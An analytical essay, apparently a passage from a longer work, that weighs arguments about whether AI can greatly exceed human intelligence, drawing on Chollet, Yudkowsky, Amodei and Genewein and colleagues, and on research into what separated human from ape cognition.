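Chalmers asks what could happen in principle, while Genewein and colleagues, in a paper first released in June 2026 and since revised, ask how it might happen with systems like today's. They use "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median person on most mental tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. For example, an ASI by their definition would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

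They describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel and speed one another up:

- **Scaling** means more computing power, larger models and more data. They estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that held for a decade, it would grow ten billion times, but nobody knows how much ability this would buy.
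- **New paradigms** would replace today's way of training large neural networks. Their effects are close to impossible to forecast.
- **Groups of AIs** could divide up work as companies and markets do, so that the group achieves what no member could.
- **Recursive improvement** means that AI systems help to create better AI. They might design better programs, produce material from which later systems learn, or specialise and reinvest the resources they save. The process could explode or fizzle out.

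Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". This qualification matters because a single ASI, in their usage, may consist of millions of copies working at once. Even if each copy were no more intelligent than an ordinary person, together they might outperform a research institute. Their judgement could therefore be correct even if no individual machine ever had a thought that a person couldn't have.

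Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that today's models, which learn mostly from concepts people have already put into words, may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but no single person of that period could have done it either. It took a scientific community more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics. A fairer test, which nobody has run, would give many copies of the model their own laboratories and the same length of time.

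If the barrier is real, an individual machine might surpass people only in speed and memory, and Chalmers's second premise would fail for the current method of training. Genewein and colleagues class even AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert Go players in 2016, as exploration of a space that humans had defined. They list other possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of good data, the cost of computing power, and the difficulty of evaluating work that no human can judge. They leave open how severe each one is, and accept that physics and logic would limit any ASI. They conclude that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, in which case AI might bring a series of large changes instead of one.

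### New gains and more of the same

Genewein and colleagues also list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. They do not sort the advantages by kind, but one useful distinction is whether people already have a weaker version of each.

| Digital advantage | Nearest human equivalent | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading and speaking | More of the same |
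| Faster internal processing | Thinking, with computers to help | More of the same |
| Larger working memory and better memorisation | A handful of items in mind, plus notes | Mostly more of the same, possibly a threshold |
| Moving to different hardware | None, since a mind stays in its brain | New, but useful only if better hardware exists |
| Exact copying of everything learned | Teaching and writing | New |
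| Direct sharing of what each copy learns | Teaching and writing | New |

More of the same ability can still make an enormous difference. A machine that reads several books in seconds does what a human reader does, but it could get through a national library, which no person could.

It is harder to tell whether working memory sets a threshold, below which some discoveries are out of reach. Someone who can hold only a few facts in mind can look up others, but has to know which ones to look up. If a discovery depended on noticing how fifty scattered facts fit together, a mind that held all fifty at once might see it immediately, while a person with a perfect library might never think to combine them. It is hard to prove that any such discoveries exist, because people would by assumption have missed them.

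Exact copying is a stronger candidate for a new discrete gain, since training one digital surgeon would be enough to produce a thousand. The gain comes with the first exact copy, and later copies add more of the same. Identical copies may also add less than expected from their number, because they share the same blind spots. Human groups benefit from differences among their members, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how far a group of near-identical models can benefit in the same way.

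Direct sharing would partly make up for this. Copies that practise different tasks can average the adjustments each makes as it learns, so that every copy benefits from the experience of all. People can't do this, though it works only among systems of the same design. Yudkowsky considers the objection that a first, crude way of passing on knowledge might multiply a civilisation's achievements more than all later refinements together. He replies that the printing press was one such refinement, and that what followed it seems to have outstripped the gains from speech or writing. Printing was hardly the only cause of the Industrial Revolution, but the example gives some reason not to assume that the first step must be the largest.

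Vinding could fairly call exact copying and direct sharing steps from zero, but if each step were large, the two together would be enough to make machines much more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky's best candidate for a repeatable gain is a mind's ability to redesign itself. Humans invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their nerve cells. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own program, then use the improved program to find the next improvement. Each redesign would start from a higher level of intelligence, as Good imagined. Hominid evolution can't show whether the gains would stay large, because natural selection worked in the same way however intelligent hominids became.

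## The view that AI will exceed humans by a wide but limited margin

Writers in the third camp think AI will become much better than the best people at most tasks, but that it will then level off, or that further gains will stop making much difference. They think even a mind that can redesign itself would probably make a few large gains and then find little left to improve. They disagree about whether the limit lies in the mind, in the tasks or in the rest of the world.

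### Chollet's ball

François Chollet argued that intelligence itself has a limit in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and says that raising it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Sanding a rough ball makes it much rounder, but once it is almost a perfect sphere, more sanding hardly changes it. He grants that even clever individuals have not quite reached the limit. Machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

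The ratio comes from the definition that Chollet gave in 2019, which treats intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Without its weights and its averages over many tasks, the definition is roughly

intelligence = (skill × difficulty of generalisation) / (prior knowledge + experience).

The difficulty of generalisation is how much the situations a system must handle differ from those it has already met. If two students start with the same knowledge and reach the same mark, but one needs ten lessons and the other a hundred, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

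Intelligence is limited, on this view, because every skill requires a minimum amount of information. Suppose a player has to identify one of 1,024 equally likely objects by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so even a mind a million times more powerful would need ten questions. A player who takes twenty questions is 50 percent efficient, and one who takes eleven is already 91 percent efficient.

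Chollet has good reason to say that a limit exists, but it is much less clear that people are close to it. His 2019 paper allowed that something could learn more efficiently than humans do. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, rejects Chollet's conclusion but offers some evidence for it from ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well someone generalises from a few examples. Towell reports that people score about 85 percent and that AI systems score much lower. People have since lost that lead, at least on the original version of the test, where the ARC Prize Foundation gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 a score of 97.5 percent in July 2026. Neither score measures how efficiently people or machines learn from experience, because a model that has trained on much of the internet brings far more experience to the puzzles than a person does. Even if people do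 learn more efficiently than today's machines, they might still be far from the limit.

The ratio also leaves out time. A player who asks ten questions in a second is as efficient as one who asks them over a week, so a machine that is no more intelligent than a person by Chollet's definition could still do a week of that person's work in a second.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argues more broadly that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory. Chollet notes that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. He also argues that civilisation has been improving its tools for thinking for thousands of years, yet science advances at a roughly constant pace because other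 parts of the system always hold it back. Finally, he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objected that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems, and illustrated this with coins. Suppose someone wants to predict a coin that may be biased, but doesn't know by how much. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

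(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. A rule that always answers 73 percent is exactly right for a coin with that bias, but Laplace's rule does well with a coin of any bias after a few hundred flips. A person is more general still, because a person can also spot patterns. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads. A player who follows it then always calls tails and is right two thirds of the time, while a person soon gets every flip right. So one mind can be more general than another in a world with patterns, whatever the theorem implies about a world without them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that using it to argue about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

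Yudkowsky's coins also illustrate what is right about Chollet's ball. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time and is otherwise random, nobody can call more than 73 percent of the flips correctly in the long run, and a player who uses Laplace's rule usually reaches that rate within a few dozen flips. But the repeating sequence would also look random to someone who knew only Laplace's rule, and they might conclude that nobody could call more than two thirds of the flips correctly. How close people are to the limit therefore depends largely on how much of what looks random to them has a pattern they can't see.

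Yudkowsky replied that the achievements of exceptional people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do, because even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and became far better than the human masters, who had centuries of accumulated knowledge to draw on. This is a good counterexample to the idea that no single system can get far beyond what a whole civilisation has achieved. It is less convincing about science, because a program can play millions of games of Go inside a computer, whereas a chemist has to wait for each reaction.

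Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed less about the pace of science. Chollet claimed that self-improving systems progress only linearly. Yudkowsky cited the exponential growth of the world economy as a counterexample, but he broadly agreed that science has moved at a steady pace in recent history. He blamed this pace on human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified machine.

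### Tasks with little left to gain

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, look for the limit in the tasks. They think that there are relatively few real tasks, such as chess, in which human limitations matter so much that AI can race past people. In many others they expect a high "irreducible error", the error that remains for even the best possible predictor because the outcome is partly random, and they think trained people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple software. (Researchers have since measured how AI does at forecasting and persuasion, with results that bear on this prediction.)

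Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who says 60 percent has an average squared error of 0.22, so a machine that forecasts perfectly would reduce that person's error by less than 5 percent.

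But the minimum of 0.21 applies only to the information that forecasters have now. A machine that read millions of local news reports might be able to sort such races into two groups, with the candidate having a 90 percent chance in three quarters of the races and a 10 percent chance in the rest. The average chance would still be 70 percent, but the smallest possible error would drop to 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis therefore also depends on assuming that no such information exists, or that people could use it just as well.

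Smith had suggested a similar limit for everyday judgement a year before Chollet's posts. He writes that talking about mathematics with Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly clever person on where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better than that at choosing a restaurant. This is plausible for lunch, where the stakes are low and tastes vary, but there may be more room for better judgement about a merger or a war, where mistakes are serious.

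The writer Clifford Sosin thinks the supply of facts limits intelligence. He thinks reasoning fills the gaps between known facts, and does so superbly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. But most of what matters to people depends on complex systems, which even a better reasoner would still have to observe. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors also grow very quickly. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a reliable forecast by only ten days.

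### When other things run short

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts that AI may become far more capable than people and asks what else would then be scarce. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots hardly help once it has run out of planes. He wants people to ask, for each task, how much adding intelligence would help.

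*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his essay, lists the five factors that he thinks will limit progress. Experiments take time, however clever the experimenter. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex to predict well. People may resist a change or have to take part in it, as patients do in a clinical trial. And nothing can break the laws of physics.

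Amodei still expects AI to have large effects. In a passage that the blog Brothers Judd quotes, he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he finds it equally implausible that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems where a large group of very clever people would greatly speed up progress. He also expects AI to help build better AI, though with less effect than many people imagine, because the other factors will matter more and more.

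Faster thinking speeds up a project less when more of the project's time is spent waiting. If a project spends a share w of its time on things that thinking can't hurry, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s) times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | project 1.8 times faster | project 2.0 times faster |
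| 10 percent | project 5.3 times faster | project 9.9 times faster |
| 2 percent | project 8.5 times faster | project 48 times faster |

Yudkowsky, in the MIRI reply, guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, their field might advance about fifty times faster. This implies that only about 2 percent of their time now goes to things they can't hurry. If the share were nearer 50 percent, the field would advance only about twice as fast. This calculation holds the number of experiments fixed, but a better thinker might learn more from each one and need fewer.

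Steve Newman, a software engineer, takes both kinds of limit seriously in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, his name for the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically important tasks. He can't tell whether a superintelligent AI would speed up AI research threefold or a thousandfold. The speedup would be closer to threefold if research is mostly routine work and waiting for models to train, and closer to a thousandfold if people keep missing breakthroughs that their own data would support. He also suspects that complex problems may rapidly become harder for any mind. For example, a chess player who considers thirty moves in each position must do thirty times the work to look one move further ahead, so a thousand times the computing power lets the player look only about two moves further ahead. Newman expects the transition to be messy and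 to last years, if not decades.

If minds have reached their limit, more laboratories will help people about as much as they help machines. If the outside world is what slows progress, an AI with faster experiments, better instruments and fewer permits to wait for will pull further ahead. Smith observes in 2026 that AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra claim that had been open for 87 years, while most people's jobs and daily lives look much the same. Either kind of limit would produce that contrast. Mathematics helps tell them apart because a proof needs no laboratory. AI has kept improving quickly at mathematics, which suggests that minds have not reached their limit there. This doesn't show how much better anyone could become at choosing a restaurant or running a country.

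### Putting a number on the margin

"Well above human" is vague without a scale. According to METR, which tests AI systems, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper reserved its highest level, "Superhuman", for AI that outperforms all skilled humans. Even a program that was only slightly better than the best person at every task would qualify.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a stricter standard for superintelligence, which it describes as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". It measures the lead over the best human in multiples of the gap between the best human and the median professional.

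The highest human chess rating is 2882. Suppose the median professional is rated 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title. The best human would then lead the median professional by 382 rating points and score about 90 points in 100 games against them. An AI that led the best human by twice that gap would be rated 2882 + 764 = 3646 and would score about 99 points in 100 games against the best human.

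The calculation gives a smaller lead if it uses odds instead of ratings. Against an opponent equal to the median professional, the median professional has odds of 1 to 1 and the best human has odds of about 9 to 1, a gap of 8. An AI that exceeded the best human by twice that gap would have odds of 25 to 1. Its rating would be only about 3060, and it would score about 74 points in 100 games against the best human. Because the definition doesn't specify a scale, it can describe either a crushing lead or a comfortable one.

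Another problem with the first answer is that its rating of 3646 is higher than 3600, the estimate for the best possible player. If that estimate is roughly right, superintelligence at chess by this definition is impossible on the usual scale, even though computers beat every human. Many other tasks have less room than chess for improvement beyond the human level, so the definition has to allow for exceptions, which is presumably why the group writes "virtually all". A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the group never defines that phrase, and that going from 98 to 99 percent of a limit can be much harder than getting to 98. The complaint is fair, since the tasks left out might be the ones that matter most.

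A single number also can't capture differences between tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to make surprising mistakes even where it excels. Such a system could be ten gaps ahead in mathematics but worse than the median professional at running a meeting.

### What a bounded mind could still do

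A machine that never became much more intelligent than the best human could still change a great deal, because people could run many copies of it. A million copies, each working at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-years of thinking a year. A research institute with a thousand staff would need ten thousand years to do as much.

Much of this work would be wasted. If nine tenths of it only repeated what other copies had already done, one million person-years would remain. As an example of how badly people combine their efforts, Yudkowsky cites a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Copies of an AI could work together better because they can share what they learn directly, but Newman points out that even a million Einsteins would spend much of their time on routine tasks or waiting for results.

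Smith thinks AI's most obvious advantage over humans is numbers. Nobody knows how to raise the birth rate much, but a country can always spend part of its income on building more data centres and robots. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city.

He thinks AI could also gather knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company does this, because the skill consists of a great many small tricks spread across its employees. If a firm recorded its workers and machines with enough sensors, an AI might find such tricks and suggest new ones to test. The AI would need speed and a large memory, but not unusual intelligence. It is unclear how much of a craftsman's skill can be picked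 up by sensors.

His most ambitious idea is that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", patterns that are too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain but that a machine can use. His example is language, which AI handles well even though linguists never reduced it to simple rules. One reader of Noahpinion replied that engineers have long controlled systems they don't fully understand, usually with simple devices that correct small deviations. The reader added that AI seems to have helped only marginally with fusion reactors so far.

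Protein folding is a stronger example. Towell points out that people tried for decades, using supercomputers, to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded. He thinks they failed because a person can hold only about seven things in mind at once, whereas thousands of parts of a protein affect one another at the same time. If he is right, this discovery needed a larger working memory than people have, which counts against Chollet's claim that external tools give people most of what machines have. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself an external tool built by people, but if such tools do most of the thinking, he would be conceding much of Towell's argument.

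### How far above people the limit might be

Intelligence may have a limit that is still far out of reach. Yudkowsky calls it the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy to assume that something is safe because it has a limit. His example is a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill a person in a fireproof suit. Similarly, knowing the speed of light would not have helped a person on horseback in 1800 predict how fast people would one day travel.

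Yudkowsky's best question for Chollet is why Chollet's arguments don't also show that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and a chimpanzee brain with better parts would presumably have had the same trouble coordinating them. An argument that intelligence has a limit just above the human level has to explain why the limit is there, and Chollet's 2017 essay does not. Yudkowsky mocks the assumption that the limit is so close in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a small-town chess player called Humman, who believes that there is a top tier of players and that he and the town's champion are both in it.

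Chollet's ball analogy offers a partial explanation. If intelligence is the ratio of skill to information, people might be close to the limit because they learn so much from so few examples. But nobody has measured how close they are across a wide range of tasks. Towell suspects that people are close to the limit only for the problems their ancestors faced, such as tracking a handful of companions. An idealised agent such as AIXI is theoretically optimal but requires unlimited computing power, so it is little evidence of how close a real mind can get to the optimum.

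A mind close to the limit on every step of a long project could still be far from the limit on the whole project. Newman observes that if a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long, the work takes four times as long. Errors compound in the same way. Suppose a person gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a machine 99.9 percent. The difference would be hard to notice on one step, but if a project has a thousand steps and any error ruins it, the machine succeeds 37 percent of the time and the person about once in 23,000 attempts.

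Errors do less damage in real projects because people check their work. If a second look catches nine errors in ten, the person also reaches 99.9 percent accuracy per step, but the checking takes extra time.

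## What changed between apes and humans

Some researchers think humans became more intelligent than apes because of a single new ability that apes lack. Others think humans have much more of a capacity that apes also have, and still others give most of the credit to culture. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about whether minds can make another gain of the same size.

### One new ability

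The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue in their book *Why Only Us* (2016) that the change was a single new ability, which they call Merge. Merge joins two items, such as words, into one unit, which it can then join to something else. For example, it can join "red" to "boat", then "the" to "red boat", then "under" to "the red boat", and so on without end.

*Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs Berwick and Chomsky's evolutionary argument. It starts from the claims that only modern humans have Merge and that nobody can have half of it. Merge is also supposed to have appeared within about 100,000 years, before people spread out of Africa. That seems too short for several mutations to arise and spread, so Berwick and Chomsky conclude that there was only one. The first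 person with the mutation had nobody to talk to, but they think its main benefit was better private thought.

De Boer and colleagues grant these assumptions and calculate how likely the story is. A helpful mutation has to occur, and then it has to spread. Spreading is not the problem. By their formula, a mutation that doubles its carrier's number of offspring has about a 49 percent chance of taking over the population. But such a mutation hardly ever occurs. Most helpful mutations help only a little, and de Boer and colleagues assume an average advantage of one thirtieth, or about 3 percent. The share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least s is then

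e^(−30s).

About 1 in 20 gives an advantage of 10 percent or more, but only about 1 in 10 trillion gives an advantage of 100 percent. In simulations, populations reached a doubling through a moderate number of steps, almost always including at least one worth between 10 and 40 percent.

The assumed average rests on a few experiments with viruses, which may be a poor guide to humans. But even if the true average were three times as large, only about 1 in 22,000 helpful mutations would double the number of offspring.

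A bigger weakness is that the calculation measures a mutation by its effect on offspring. Merge might have helped its first carriers only modestly and had its enormous effects much later, once people had accumulated more to think about. Mutations that give a 10 percent advantage are not especially rare, and by the formula Yudkowsky used for hominids, one would spread through 15,000 people in about 190 generations, or roughly 5,000 years. De Boer and colleagues refute Berwick and Chomsky's argument that one mutation is more likely than several. But they go too far in concluding that the probabilities rule out a single mutation, because that follows only if Merge brought its whole advantage at once.

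The claim that nobody can have half of Merge is also doubtful. *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019) argues that an operation that is indivisible in a theory of grammar need not have appeared in a single biological step. An all-or-nothing operation can still depend on several parts, which could have evolved separately.

*A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* makes a related point about nesting, the placing of parts within larger parts. Making coffee involves smaller goals, such as grinding the beans, within a larger one, but it doesn't require the ability to nest goals without limit. If animals nest their actions to a small depth, human grammar could have developed from that ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, report that macaques learned to treat sequences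 of symbols as nested, though only after extra training. They add that people soon reach a limit too. Most readers get lost in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", even though it is grammatical.

Chomsky's supporters can reply that poor memory hides an unlimited ability, just as a person who can multiply any two numbers on paper may fail to do it in their head. If they are right, Merge supports the view that the human gain could happen only once, because a mind that can already combine symbols without limit can't acquire that ability again. Another gain of the same size would need a different ability. But Merge can't have been enough by itself, because programs have nested symbols this way since the 1950s, and nobody would call those early programs intelligent.

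### More of what apes have

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, counted the nerve cells in brains instead of guessing from their size. She dissolved brain tissue into an even liquid, counted the cell nuclei in small samples and scaled up the result. In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), she estimated that the average human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, some 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer heavily involved in planning and language. By her estimates, a chimpanzee's brain has about a third as many nerve cells in total.

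Among primates, including humans, brain weight rises roughly in step with the number of nerve cells. In rodents it rises faster, because larger rodent brains also have larger nerve cells. A rodent with 86 billion nerve cells, about as many as a human has, would need a brain weighing over 30 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, unusually large but ordinary in design.

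The number of nerve cells in a brain is only a rough guide to intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Pilot whales are harder to explain, because researchers estimated in 2014 that one species has about twice as many nerve cells in its cortex as people do. These whales may be more intelligent than they seem, or they may have had little use for inventions because they live in the sea and have no hands, but in either case their nerve cells alone did not produce science.

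The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi make a broader claim about capacity, which they define as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory and attention. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which explain human intelligence by one special talent for grammar, social life or tools. People beat other primates at nearly everything, including tasks unrelated to these talents.

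One such task is to find the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 attempts to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while children aged three to five needed about 200. People can also learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

These comparisons are not entirely fair, since a four-year-old already has language and is used to being shown things. In a fairer comparison, researchers taught a child and a bonobo to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, starting when each was three months old. During nine months of tests at around the age of two, the average length of the child's utterances rose from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood far more than he produced and could use word order to tell who should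 do what, but he had trouble with requests that named two things at once. That fits a limited capacity better than a complete absence of grammar, though the study included only one bonobo and one child.

### How a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind

Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A mind that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. An observer who saw only the results might think one mind had the ability and the other lacked it. On a task with three steps, the same minds would succeed 73 and 97 percent of the time and seem fairly similar.

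| Steps in the task | 90 percent per step | 99 percent per step | 99.9 percent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 percent | 97 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 20 | 12 percent | 82 percent | 98 percent |
| 200 | less than one in a billion | 13 percent | 82 percent |

Each time the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, a mind can manage tasks ten times as long with about the same success. This gain can repeat, but only if there are longer tasks worth doing. On the 20-step task, the next tenfold reduction in errors raises success from 82 percent to 98, a much smaller gain than the earlier rise from 12 to 82.

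Cantlon and Piantadosi similarly conclude that a small difference in memory might let people find rules that baboons can't. Someone who has seen only A, B, A can't tell whether AB is repeating, because that depends on the fourth letter. They used a program that searches for the shortest rule behind a sequence of symbols. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner can only memorise it. Rules become worth finding once a learner can hold more than four or five items. In a test in which subjects tapped locations in order, baboons did reliably better than chance only with three or four items, while people managed up to six.

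They also cite an old theorem about computers whose memory can grow with the length of the input, n. If the memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)), the computer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. It can check that a string alternates between a and b, but it can't check whether a long row of a's is followed by an equally long row of b's. With more memory, it can recognise some patterns outside this class, so a difference in amount produces a difference in kind. But the theorem doesn't separate humans from apes, because every brain has a fixed amount of memory and so, strictly speaking, a person without paper is limited to the same simplest class as a chimpanzee.

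Another theorem that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite bears more directly on whether jumps in intelligence can be repeated. In theory, no matter how much memory a computer has relative to the size of its input, a sufficiently large increase lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before, though nothing guarantees that anybody wants to solve those problems.

The capacity account favours the view that further large gains are possible. Humans may have permanently crossed the four-item threshold, but there could be higher thresholds, and a machine can have more memory than any brain. The account's main weakness, as Cantlon and Piantadosi admit, is that nobody can yet measure general capacity directly. If researchers infer a species' capacity from its test results, they can't then use that capacity to explain the same results.

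### Do chimpanzees have better working memory?

The capacity account would be hard to defend if chimpanzees had better working memory than people. Vinding accepts that they do, and the claim is common. It comes largely from experiments in Japan in which numerals appear on a touchscreen, then turn into blank squares that the subject has to touch in numerical order. In results published in 2007, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu did better than university students when the numerals stayed visible for only about a fifth of a second.

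Ayumu had practised far more than the students. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees trained for a year in four weekly sessions of 50 trials, or about 10,000 trials in all. The psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising the task. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) reported that people with practice could do better than he did. These studies were small, but they were enough to show that the students' results were not the human limit.

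The advantage also depends on the number of items. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five numerals, but with six they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people. In the card game where players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs, chimpanzees and macaques struggle even with fewer than four cards, while people can manage twelve. There is no good evidence that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. They are very good at one kind of brief visual memory, but people with practice seem to be at least as good.

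This only partly supports Cantlon and Piantadosi, however. If a chimpanzee can remember the order of five or six numerals, it can hold more than the four items needed to notice a repeated pair, so the number of items can't be the whole difference between apes and humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi can also point to how long a mind holds information and how well it combines it, but their argument is most precise about the number of items.

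### A gene that enlarges the cortex

The number of nerve cells in the cortex depends mostly on the cells that divide before birth to produce them, so a small genetic change that made these dividing cells more numerous could have a large effect. ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have among living species, appears to increase their number. It arose roughly five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, and a later change to a single DNA letter gave it its present effect.

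In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into common marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are nearly smooth. They included the human DNA that controls when and where the gene is active, so that it would be active much as it is in people. About 50 days before they were due, the altered fetuses had more of the dividing cells, more nerve cells in the upper layers of the cortex, and a larger cortex with folds in places where marmosets normally have none.

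The experiment shows that one gene can enlarge a primate's cortex, but it didn't test intelligence, because the researchers chose for ethical reasons not to let any of the altered marmosets be born. Other researchers reported in 2021 that adult mice with the gene had more flexible memories, which is suggestive, but flexible memory is still a long way from language. The gene also can't explain the human gain by itself. Neanderthals had it too, and hominid brains stayed close to the size of a chimpanzee's for a couple of million years after it arose, though the single-letter change in it may have come later.

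If ARHGAP11B did contribute to human intelligence, then one small change had a large effect, which is close to a discrete gain. In principle, such a gain could be repeated, because another mutation could increase the number of dividing cells again. In animals, the limits on energy, wiring and birth would eventually hinder further increases.

### Culture that keeps going

A larger cortex is not much use to an animal that has little to learn from others. Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that cumulative culture is not unique to humans. Ten years ago, many researchers thought it was what set humans apart. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives some of their examples from other animals. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and ants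 have done this for so long that the fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. The songs of humpback whales spread between groups and become more complex over time.

Not everyone accepts such examples. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals "limited, circumstantial and contested". The best experimental evidence may come from homing pigeons. Researchers let pairs of pigeons fly home together and repeatedly replaced the experienced bird with a new one. With successive replacements, the routes became more direct than those of pigeons that flew alone or always with the same partner.

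Pigeons may not need much intelligence to accumulate improvements to their routes home. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced the improvement with simulated birds that had no sophisticated communication or thought. Whether or not this counts as culture, it can continue only until the route is a straight line, because no route is shorter.

Morgan and Feldman think this is the general rule for animals. Animal cultures can accumulate changes, but they eventually reach a limit and stop. The other forms of inheritance that Morgan and Feldman examined, such as chemical marks on DNA that parents pass to their young, also reach a limit. Human culture, by contrast, is "open-ended", with no known limit.

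They trace this to how people think about their actions. Morgan gives the example of making porridge for his sons, which requires him to fetch the equipment, measure the ingredients, cook them and serve them. Each of these goals has its own steps. Animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences or goals within goals, which would limit what their cultures can pass on. In an experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one- or two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children copied a three-stage solution.

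*Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* provides some evidence that chimpanzees' tool-use sequences typically have less nesting than those of people making stone tools. Making later Acheulean hand-axes also involved more nesting than making the simpler, earlier Oldowan flakes. However, the estimates for chimpanzees and Oldowan toolmakers overlap.

On the open-ended account, a culture can become open-ended only once, but nothing in the account implies that later gains must be small. Nobody can observe that a culture will never stop improving. People have not reached a limit yet, but neither have pigeons that are halfway to a straight route, and their improvement ends once the route is straight.

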